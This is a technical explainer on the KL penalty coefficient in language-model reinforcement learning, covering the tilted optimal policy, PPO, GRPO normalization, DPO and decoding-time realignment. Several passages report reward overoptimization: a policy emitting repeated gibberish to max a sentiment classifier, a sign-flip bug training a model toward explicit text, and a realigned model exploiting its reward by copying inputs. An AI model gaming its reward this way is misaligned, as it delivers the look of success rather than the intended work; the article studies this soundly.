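# The KL penalty coefficient: between imitating a reference policy and maximizing reward

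## The penalized objective and its parts

The KL penalty coefficient, usually written β, sets how closely a language model must keep to its earlier behaviour during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, and without a constraint it moves the model towards whatever scores highest, which may be text no person would want to read. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from a fixed earlier model, called the reference. The policy that maximizes this penalized score is close to a copy of the reference when β is large, and depends almost entirely on the original score when β is near zero.

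### Policy, reward and reference

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Sampling one token, appending it and repeating the step produces a response. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

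In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. A language model is a policy whose actions are responses, and π stands for the model being trained.

The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores a response. It can come from a second neural network trained to predict human judgments. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four possible continuations of a text, asked them to pick the best, and fitted a network whose scores predicted the choices. They then rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's responses, which matters because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. A verifiable reward instead comes from a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing its final answer with the known one. *Binary Rewards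 and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the simplest version, in which the program returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other.

The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model against which the trainer measures change. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, describes it as usually the initial model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses. Training usually starts from the reference itself, so the divergence starts at zero. The pretrained model can also be modified in other ways before it serves as the reference. For some of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues first trained the language model GPT-2 further on a corpus of books, then sharpened its probabilities so that likely tokens became likelier. The penalty pulled the trained policy towards that modified model.

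### Divergence in nats

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is an average over responses that the policy itself produces:

KL(π, π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The difference of logarithms is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. Weighting these by the policy's probabilities gives a divergence of 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. A single response can contribute a negative amount, as B does here, but the divergence is never negative. If the policy always answers A, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Always giving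 one response that the reference gives with probability p produces a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, which is 4.6 nats for a response the reference gives one time in a hundred and 10 nats for one it gives about once in 22,000.

The order of the two distributions matters. The penalty averages over the policy's responses, and the literature often calls this order the reverse KL. Averaging over the reference's responses instead would give 0.511 nats for the 0.9/0.1 policy and an infinite divergence for the policy that has dropped B. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models after pretraining, that the reverse KL penalizes the policy for placing probability where the reference would not. The penalty for giving up a response that the reference often gave is comparatively small.

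### The objective

Training with the penalty seeks the policy that maximizes

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where E is the average over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them, and the divergence is likewise an average over prompts. The first term rises with the share of high-reward responses, whatever those responses look like. The second term is largest, at zero, when the policy matches the reference exactly, and it takes no account of reward.

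In the two-response example, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. The table gives J for three policies at four values of β.

| Policy | Divergence (nats) | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: A half the time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A nine times in ten | 0.368 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Always A | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −0.39 |

Of these three policies, always answering A is best when β is 0 or 0.1, the 0.9/0.1 policy is best when β is 1, and the reference is best when β is 2. The best policy overall usually lies between policies like these. It is the reference with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

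Dymetman notes that when β = 0, the objective depends only on expected reward, which can lead to what he calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. As β grows without limit, the penalty for departing from the reference outweighs any finite gain in reward, so the best policy approaches the reference. The same two limits appear outside machine learning. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* uses this objective to model an agent that is penalized for deviating from its default behaviour.

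Trainers rarely compute J directly. They draw responses from the policy and give each one the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

whose average is J. This needs only the probability of the sampled response under each of the two models, and both models can supply it.

### Why longer responses diverge more

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's is a sum over tokens. Averaging over responses sampled from the policy shows that the KL divergence for whole responses equals the sum, over positions, of the expected divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, given prefixes sampled from the policy. No term in this sum is negative, so extra tokens can increase the total but not reduce it.

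A divergence in nats per response is hard to interpret without knowing how long the responses are. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy continue a passage with 24 tokens and adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats, or about 0.42 nats per token. At the same rate, a 1,000-token response would accumulate about 417 nats. A real policy may not diverge so evenly, since it may change a few decisive tokens and leave the rest alone.

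### Where the objective came from

Dymetman traces the objective to work on optimal control by Hilbert Kappen in 2005 and Emo Todorov in 2007. In an ordinary control problem, the controller picks an action, and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Todorov let the controller choose those probabilities directly. In Todorov (2009), each step carries a penalty for the current state plus a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the dynamics the controller imposes and the "passive" dynamics, meaning what the system would do if left alone. The controller can impose almost any dynamics, but it cannot make possible a transition that has probability zero under the passive dynamics, as the lecture slides of Todorov (2014) explain. Likewise, no finite reward can offset the penalty when a language model gives any probability to a response that has probability zero under the reference.

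*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) expresses the control cost as a KL divergence over whole trajectories. The best distribution over trajectories is then the one produced by the passive dynamics, multiplied by the exponential of minus the accumulated state costs and rescaled. This formulation was attractive partly because a linear recursion backwards through time computes that distribution, whereas general control problems require solving a nonlinear equation. Replacing the passive dynamics with the reference policy and negative cost with reward gives the language-model objective with β equal to one.

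In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies, froze a copy of it, and used reinforcement learning to make a second copy follow rules of music theory while staying near the frozen one. A second experiment did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. They argued that neither the data nor the rules should be fully trusted, because a network trained only on data writes melodies that wander, and hand-written rules capture only part of what makes a melody pleasing. Earlier projects had started from a pretrained network and let reinforcement learning overwrite it. The objective in *Sequence Tutor* divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the divergence. This has the same optimum as subtracting c times the divergence from the reward, so c is equivalent to β. Of the KL-control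 algorithms they adapted, one measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy and another from a uniform distribution over actions. Using a model trained on data as the fixed reference was, by their account, new.

Three years later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI followed that work with a much larger model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a reward learned from people. They trained the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts.

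### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty, but not all of them apply to every kind of training.

One purpose is to act as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and many reinforcement learning methods add a reward for it so that the policy does not settle too early on one response. Expanding the penalty shows the connection:

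−β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · entropy of π + β · average of log π_ref(y | x)

The first part favours variety, and the second favours responses that are probable under the reference. If the reference were uniform over a fixed set of responses, the second part would be constant and the penalty would act only as an entropy bonus.

The penalty is also meant to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model was initially trained on comparisons between the reference's responses, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. A policy that optimizes for these scores too strongly can gain reward while its responses get worse, which is called overoptimization. Ziegler and colleagues also addressed this more directly by continuing to collect human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them. In their experiments, this mattered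 for summarization but not for the style tasks.

The last purpose, keeping the text coherent and on topic, applies only to the style tasks. Labelers in those tasks judged only how happy or how descriptive a continuation was, so the team relied on the penalty for this and described the penalty as part of the task definition. A more accurate reward model would not have removed the need for the penalty, because the reward was not meant to measure coherence.

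To show what happens without the penalty, the team trained a model against a classifier that scored text for positive sentiment. The published samples are gibberish, and the policy continued three unrelated passages with the same string, which ends "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score corresponded to a 99.97 percent probability of positive sentiment. A second run replaced the penalty with a plain entropy bonus. The output varied slightly more, but it was still gibberish and scored about the same. In this setting, keeping the output readable required the pull towards the reference's text, not just more variety.

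A coding error at OpenAI showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without making its content acceptable. The error flipped the sign of the reward, which by itself would usually have produced incoherent text. But it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while being trained toward the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only that, even from innocent prompts.

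The case for a penalty changes with verifiable rewards, because a program that checks answers does not lose its validity the way a learned reward model does. Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to overoptimization and gives this as a reason the penalty now plays a smaller role.

### PPO and GRPO

Much of the published evidence on β comes from two training algorithms. One is PPO, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between sampling from the policy and making several passes of updates on the samples. It uses a second network, the value function, to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. It also removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, for example 20 percent, from its value under the policy that drew the sample. Because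 this limit is relative to that recent policy, it restrains each update but doesn't bound the total distance from π_ref. The KL penalty is separate, and standard practice in language-model training is to subtract it from the reward at each token.

*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, 64 in the paper's experiments. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It adds the KL term to the training loss instead of the reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the trainer needs to hold only the policy and the reference in memory.

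## How the coefficient and the reward scale set the temperature of the optimal policy

The policy that maximizes the penalized objective can be derived in a few lines of algebra and doesn't depend on the training algorithm. It depends on β only through the ratio r/β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

### Deriving the tilted policy

Take a single prompt, and suppose the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

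J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Taking out a factor of −β, and writing r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), puts everything inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let Z be its actual sum, and divide by it:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

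Substituting Z · π*(y) for the bracket and separating out log Z gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on the policy. The other term is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So the tilted policy π* is the only optimum, and its score is β log Z. The same argument holds for every prompt, each with its own Z.

The identity also implies that a policy scores β below the optimum for each nat of its divergence from π*. In the earlier two-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy answers A 73 percent of the time and scores 0.62. A policy that answers A 90 percent of the time diverges from it by 0.09 nats, so it scores 0.09 lower, at 0.53.

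Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π* as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and training fits a network to the posterior by reducing KL(π, π*). They value this view because it distinguishes a badly chosen target from a poor approximation to a good one. Both problems can occur. Z is a sum over every possible response, too many to enumerate, and a network that shares its parameters across all prompts may be unable to represent π* exactly.

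### Odds between two responses

Z cancels when one compares two responses, a and b, to the same prompt:

log[ π*(a) / π*(b) ] = log[ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

Under the optimal policy, the log-odds between two responses differ from those under the reference by the responses' reward difference divided by β. A response that is k times less likely than another under the reference must therefore have a reward β · ln k higher to become equally likely. For a response 60 times less likely, that difference is 4.1 units of reward at β = 1 and 0.41 at β = 0.1.

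In this equation, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts, because it cancels in the difference between any two rewards for the same prompt.

Korbak and colleagues call β a temperature, by analogy with physics, where a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Here, negative reward takes the place of energy. Whether a temperature is high or low depends on how much rewards differ between responses, so a β of 0.1 is low when they differ by 3 units and high when they differ by 0.01.

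### Four responses at three temperatures

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, and the best one is the rarest under the reference.

| Response | Reward | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.569 | 0.263 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.314 | 0.357 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| C | 2 | 0.09 | 0.104 | 0.292 | 0.0004 |
| D | 3 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.088 | 0.9996 |
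| Expected reward | | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.003 | 0.38 | 4.60 |

At β = 1, Z is 0.6 + 0.815 + 0.665 + 0.201 = 2.281, and dividing each term by this sum gives the column. The ratio of D's probability to A's grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, from 1/60 to about 1/3. B is now the most likely response, although two others have higher rewards. At β = 0.1, the ratio grows by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion, and A's higher probability under the reference no longer matters. The divergence of 4.60 nats is almost that of a policy that always gives D.

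Multiplying the rewards by ten, to 0, 10, 20 and 30, while leaving β at 1 gives exactly the same terms of Z as in the β = 0.1 column. D therefore again has probability 0.9996, and the divergence is again 4.60 nats. Only the value of the objective changes, from 2.54 to 25.4. The two runs have the same optimal policy even though their coefficients differ by a factor of ten, so comparing the coefficients alone would be misleading.

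The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum. Song and Zhu (2026) tested this assumption in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next step of a task from a small fixed set, with 8 safety tests in one task and 12 checkpoints of a physics problem in the other. They knew the reward for every move, and they estimated the model's probabilities before and after training from 4,096 samples per starting step. With one fitted number per task, the tilted-policy formula predicted the changes in probability reasonably well, with a correlation between predicted and measured changes of 0.76 for the safety tests and 0.89 for the physics checkpoints.

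Song and Zhu introduced a ratio to account for real training making only a finite number of updates. It divides the β that best describes the trained policies by the nominal β, which fell each round because the trainers kept refreshing the reference. The fitted ratio was 3.04 in one task and 3.45 in the other. The policies had roughly the predicted form, but they had moved only as far as an optimum with about three times the nominal penalty.

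### Normalizing the reward

Many training programs rescale rewards, which changes the temperature even when β is fixed. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of s, dividing them by s gives the same optimal policy as using the raw scores with a coefficient of s · β. With s = 4, a β of 0.1 on the rescaled rewards is equivalent to 0.4 on the raw scores.

A learned reward model needs some convention of this kind. Ziegler and colleagues fitted theirs with a loss that depends only on score differences within a prompt, so the offset is undetermined. The offset cannot affect the optimal policy, but the size of the differences does, and that size can change whenever someone refits the model. In the runs where they kept collecting human comparisons, they refitted the reward model 19 times, each time from a new random final layer. Their normalization kept β comparable across fits.

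Scaling rewards to unit variance over the whole dataset does not give every prompt the same temperature. Part of that variance comes from differences in average score between prompts, which cancel when the policy is normalized for each prompt. Only the spread among responses to the same prompt affects the optimal policy. With a β of 0.1, the odds between two responses can shift by at most a factor of e if the prompt's scores all lie within 0.1 of each other, but by as much as e⁵⁰ if they span 5 units.

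### GRPO's division by the standard deviation

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation with division by one global standard deviation. Global division changes the KL coefficient by the same factor for every prompt, while per-group division acts like a separate coefficient for each prompt. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) write this coefficient as β · σ for large groups, where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's reward under the current policy.

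For a reward of 1 or 0 and a success rate of p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 0.1 at 1 percent. Vojnovic and Yun give β = 0.04 as the default in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. At that value, the log-odds of a correct response over an incorrect one would shift by 1/0.04 = 25 without normalization. Dividing the reward by σ raises the shift to 50 at a success rate of 50 percent and to about 251 at 1 percent. With 0/1 rewards, the division always lowers the temperature, most of all for prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

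This scheme is attractive partly because it appears to treat prompts evenly, at least when β is large. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates that, with a standardized 0/1 reward, the divergence between the reference and its tilted optimum is about 1/(2β²) whatever the success rate p, whereas with the raw reward it is proportional to p(1 − p). These results use only the leading term of an expansion for large β. At β = 0.04 that term is 312 nats for the standardized reward, but a divergence of 0.69 nats is enough to reach certain success on a prompt that the reference solves half the time.

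Treating β · σ as the coefficient is also only an approximation, because σ depends on the policy, which changes during training. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the consequences for 0/1 rewards, leaving out GRPO's clipping and assuming that each round of training reaches its optimum. The policy after each round is then an exact tilt of the reference, with

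log-odds of success = log-odds under the reference + 1 / ( β √(p(1 − p) + ε) )

where p is the success rate in the previous round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A success rate that reproduces itself under this rule is a fixed point. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above the reference's own success rate, but there can be several, and the sequence need not settle at any of them. With β = 5 and a reference that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the first round has a tiny σ and a strong tilt, which takes the success rate to 35 percent. That makes σ fifteen times larger, the tilt weakens, and the next round brings the success rate back down to 0.15 percent.

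Real updates are much smaller than these jumps. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with β = 0.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Success rates on some test questions rose quickly to 100 percent, while others oscillated. The average rose from 21 to 37.5 percent over one pass through the training data. At that β, the formula's smallest possible shift is 20, enough to make success nearly certain on almost any question the model could ever solve, so training stopped far short of the calculated optimum.

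*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the same behaviour with a single objective. For 0/1 rewards, dividing by σ is equivalent to maximizing 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p, because the slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The function becomes steep again as p approaches 1, so more than one success rate can be stable. The paper also considers subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before the division, but objects that σ then reweights the penalty differently on every prompt. For a single prompt, however, dividing both terms by the same number keeps their balance the same, so the optimum is again the one for the nominal β. The division does change how much each prompt influences the shared network.

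The form of GRPO's penalty takes its resting point further from an exponential tilt. Vojnovic and Yun show that the original penalty term has the gradient of a KL divergence with its two distributions in the opposite order. With A(y) for the standardized advantage, the policy at rest satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) / ( 1 − A(y)/β )

instead of being proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(A(y)/β). The two nearly agree while A/β is small. They differ a great deal at β = 1 on a question that the reference answers correctly half the time: this formula gives 85 percent correct, while Mroueh's rule, which uses the ordinary KL divergence, climbs to nearly 100.

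With small groups, normalization removes the reward scale altogether. In a group of two, the better response has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap between their rewards. For larger groups, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds a further distortion that depends on group size and has no simple formula. The paper studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With these rewards, normalization moved the calculated resting point by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter policies ended within 0.01 of the calculated point for groups of four and eight.

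Erasing the scale is harmful when the reward is noisy. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, a learned reward model still gives them slightly different scores, and the division makes those differences as large as real ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses under a learned reward, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. Sampling error has a similar effect. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in a prompt's normalized gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance, so the prompts with the lowest effective coefficients tend to have the least reliable updates.

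### The same coefficient in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. It has no separate reward model, and the trainer never samples from the policy or calculates a penalty, yet its loss contains a β. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set out where it comes from. Solving the tilted-policy formula for the reward gives

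r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

so any policy is the optimum for some reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a person prefers one response to another equal the difference in their rewards. Z cancels in the difference, leaving

log-odds of preferring a to b = β · ( log[ π(a) / π(b) ] − log[ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] )

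Training adjusts π until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The equation rearranges the odds formula above. If people prefer a to b nine times in ten, the log-odds of that preference are 2.2, so the policy's log-odds must shift by 2.2 at β = 1 and by 22 at β = 0.1.

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the unit of reward as one unit of log-odds in human preference, so a DPO coefficient has a definite scale, unlike a coefficient applied to an arbitrary reward model. Lee and colleagues describe β as the inverse temperature of a preference classifier, since a larger β makes the predicted preferences more confident for a given policy. This is consistent with β's role as a temperature, because when the preferences are fixed instead, a larger β makes the policy that fits them move less from the reference.

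### Changing β after training

Since every optimum for a given reward is a tilt of the same reference, a policy trained at one β contains the information needed for all the others. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this to change the coefficient without retraining. Dividing the trained policy by the reference recovers exp(r/β) up to a constant, and raising that ratio to a power λ gives exp(λr/β). The optimum for a coefficient of β/λ is therefore

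π*(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [ π*(β)(y) / π_ref(y) ]^λ

In the four-response example, the ratios of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference's at β = 1 are 0.44, 1.19, 3.24 and 8.80. Raising them to the tenth power, multiplying by the reference probabilities and rescaling reproduces the β = 0.1 column. More generally, an exponent of λ = 0 gives the reference, λ = 1 gives the trained policy, and larger values move further from the reference than the trained policy does.

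The formula is exact for whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time, so Liu and colleagues apply it to each next-token distribution. This takes only a weighted sum of the two models' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities), with weight λ on the trained model's logits and 1 − λ on the reference's. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed for generation.

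The error comes from averaging over possible continuations. Under the exact optimum, a token's probability is the reference's multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference might finish the response. When the coefficient is β/λ, the correct multiplier is the average of exp(λr/β), but the token-by-token method uses the average of exp(r/β) raised to the power λ. The two are equal if every continuation has the same reward. Otherwise, the correct multiplier, which takes the power before averaging, is larger when λ is above 1.

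Suppose the reference is equally likely to begin with either of two tokens. One always leads to a reward of 1, and the other leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. When β is lowered from 1 to 0.2, so that λ = 5, the risky token has a probability of 98.7 percent under the exact optimum but 89.7 percent under the approximation. The approximation gives too little weight to openings that could lead to a very good response but might not.

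The method nevertheless matched retrained models well in tests by Liu and colleagues. They trained a model to summarize Reddit posts with β = 0.1, realigned it to coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01, and compared the results with models retrained at each value. A larger language model judged the summaries for 1,000 posts. The two sets of models had similar win rates even at λ = 10, and both showed that 0.1 was too large a coefficient for that task. Similar win rates are enough for choosing a coefficient before retraining, one of the uses Liu and colleagues propose, but they do not prove that the distributions agree.

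Large values of λ can degrade the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a realigned chat model gave instructions at λ = 0, advised strongly against it at λ = 1, and ran words together at λ = 10. In another task, the model had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose, and at λ = 5 it copied the arguments verbatim and inserted stray characters. Liu and colleagues attribute the copying to the model exploiting the reward, which an exact optimum might also do at such a low coefficient. But a trained network only approximates its optimum, and raising its ratio to a high power magnifies its errors.

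### Changing the reference's temperature too

Lowering β is different from lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that makes a model favour its likelier outputs. Raising the whole tilted policy to a power λ gives π_ref^λ · exp(λr/β), which sharpens the reference as well as strengthening the tilt. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study the general family in which the two can vary separately. With β as the penalty coefficient (they use the letter for its inverse), it is

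π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary tilted policy. A larger α gives the reference's probabilities more weight, and α = 0 gives them none, so the reference determines only which responses are possible. In the four-response example at β = 1, response D has a probability of 0.088 when α = 1, 0.003 when α = 2 and 0.64 when α = 0.

This policy maximizes the usual objective after one adds β(α − 1) · log π_ref(y) to the reward. Expanding the penalty as before turns the objective into

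expected reward + β · entropy of π + αβ · average of log π_ref(y)

The ordinary penalty ties the weight on variety to the weight on text that is probable under the reference, and α lets the two be set separately. Ziegler and colleagues made a similar adjustment by sharpening their reference before training, but they did it token by token, which is not quite the same as sharpening whole responses.

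Wang and colleagues sample from the family approximately, without training a policy to match it. They draw several candidates from the reference and choose one at random, with weights proportional to exp((α − 1) · log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β). The distribution of the chosen candidate approaches the intended one as the number of candidates grows. They set α and 1/β using a small sample of prompts with trusted scores, and they allow 1/β to be negative for cases where the reward model is so wrong that reversing its scores gives a better guide.

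## How much reward a given divergence allows

Each value of β has an optimal policy, with an expected reward and a divergence from the reference. As β falls from a very large value towards zero, the reward and divergence of the optimal policy trace the reward-divergence curve, which gives the highest expected reward attainable at each divergence. The slope of the curve at any point is β, and its rise depends on how rewards vary among the reference's responses.

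### The slope of the curve

The algebra is simpler in terms of s = 1/β, the strength of the tilt. For a single prompt, let π_s be the tilted policy at strength s, R its expected reward and K its divergence from the reference. Its log-probabilities are

log π_s(y) = log π_ref(y) + s · r(y) − log Z

The derivative of log Z with respect to s is R, so a small increase in s changes each probability at the rate π_s(y) · (r(y) − R). Responses with above-average reward become more probable, and the others become less probable. Multiplying this rate by r(y) and summing over responses gives

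dR/ds = Σ π_s(y) · ( r(y) − R ) · r(y) = Var(r)

where the variance is under the tilted policy, not the reference. The divergence is the policy's average of log π_s − log π_ref, which equals s · R − log Z. Its derivative is R + s · Var(r) − R, so

dK/ds = s · Var(r)

Dividing the first rate by the second leaves

dR/dK = 1/s = β

At the optimum, a slight increase in divergence raises reward by β units per nat, the same rate at which the penalty grows. If reward rose faster than the penalty, moving further from the reference would raise the objective.

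Both rates fall to zero once the policy concentrates on the best responses, because the variance disappears. In the earlier four-response example, the variance under the tilted policy is 0.87 at β = 1 and about 0.0004 at β = 0.1, so reducing β further would change almost nothing.

### A penalty and a budget give the same policies

Instead of charging for divergence, a trainer could set a KL budget and look for the policy with the highest expected reward within it. The tilted policies solve this problem too. Suppose the tilted policy for some β has divergence K, and take any other policy π whose divergence is no larger. The tilted policy maximizes reward minus β times divergence, so

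reward of π − β · (divergence of π) ≤ R − β · K

Since the penalty for π is no larger than the penalty for the tilted policy, the reward of π cannot be higher than R. The tilted policy therefore has the highest reward of any policy with a divergence of K or less.

The converse holds because K rises continuously with s whenever the rewards differ, so each budget between zero and the curve's end corresponds to exactly one β. If the reference gives the highest-reward responses a total probability of p, the curve ends at ln(1/p) nats, and any larger budget has no effect. Mroueh (2024) states both versions of the problem and gives their common solution in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. In the budget version, β is the Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the policy's divergence equals the budget.

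Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy for a budget of 5 nats, because the matching β also grows tenfold. With a fixed β, the same change tilts the policy much more strongly toward high-reward outputs. A budget is therefore easier to reuse with a different reward model than a coefficient is, although the same budget can allow very different changes to the policy under different rewards.

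When the divergence budget applies to the average over prompts, every prompt has the same β, and the policy diverges more from the reference on prompts whose responses differ widely in reward. Limiting the divergence on each prompt separately would require a different β for each one.

### The gain as a sum of two divergences

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the gain in expected reward over the reference. It starts from the equation behind DPO, r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Averaging this over the tilted policy's responses gives β · KL(π*, π_ref) + β log Z. Averaging it over the reference's responses gives −β · KL(π_ref, π*) + β log Z. The difference is the gain:

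gain = β · [ KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π*) ]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which is symmetric in the two distributions. In the two-response example at β = 1, the optimal policy answers A 73.1 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, a gain of 0.231. The two divergences are 0.111 and 0.120 nats, which also sum to 0.231.

This formula requires the optimal policy, which nobody has before training. But we can estimate both the gain and the divergence from the reference policy alone, by sampling many responses, scoring them and weighting each by exp(r/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that the estimates usually stabilized with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. The estimates needed more samples when β was small, because a few high-reward samples then account for most of the total weight.

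### When rewards follow a normal distribution

Suppose the rewards of the reference's responses to a prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying a normal density by exp(r/β) and rescaling it gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean of μ + σ²/β. Since the variance under the tilted policy stays at σ², the two rates are easy to integrate from zero to s = 1/β:

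gain = σ²/β

divergence = σ²/(2β²)

Eliminating β gives

gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

Doubling the gain in expected reward takes four times the divergence. The first nat of divergence raises it by 1.41σ, the second by 0.59σ and the tenth by 0.23σ.

With σ = 1, a β of 1 raises the average reward by 1 at a KL divergence of half a nat. A β of 0.1 raises it by 10 at 50 nats, which is hard to believe for a real reward because the average response would have to score ten standard deviations above the reference's mean. If the reference's rewards are normally distributed, it produces a response that good less than once in 10²³ attempts. We could not feasibly draw enough samples to check whether the distribution is still normal that far out. It cannot be if the reward has a maximum ten standard deviations or less above the mean.

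With a finite set of responses, no policy can score above the best response, and divergence beyond ln(1/p) allows no further gain in reward, where p is the reference's probability of giving that response. The table compares normally distributed rewards with the simplest finite case, in which the reference is equally likely to give a response with reward +1 or −1. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

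| β | Normal: gain | Normal: divergence (nats) | Two responses: gain | Two responses: divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

At β = 10 the two cases are almost identical, because the effect of a weak tilt depends only on the reward's variance. At β = 0.1 the gain and divergence in the finite case have reached their limits, and the normal formula overestimates the gain by a factor of ten and the divergence by a factor of seventy.

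### An upper limit for any policy

The square-root formula is also an upper limit for a wider class of rewards. A reward is sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ² if, for every number t,

average over the reference of exp( t · (r − μ) ) ≤ exp( t²σ²/2 )

The condition roughly requires that extreme rewards be no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ², which satisfies the condition with equality.

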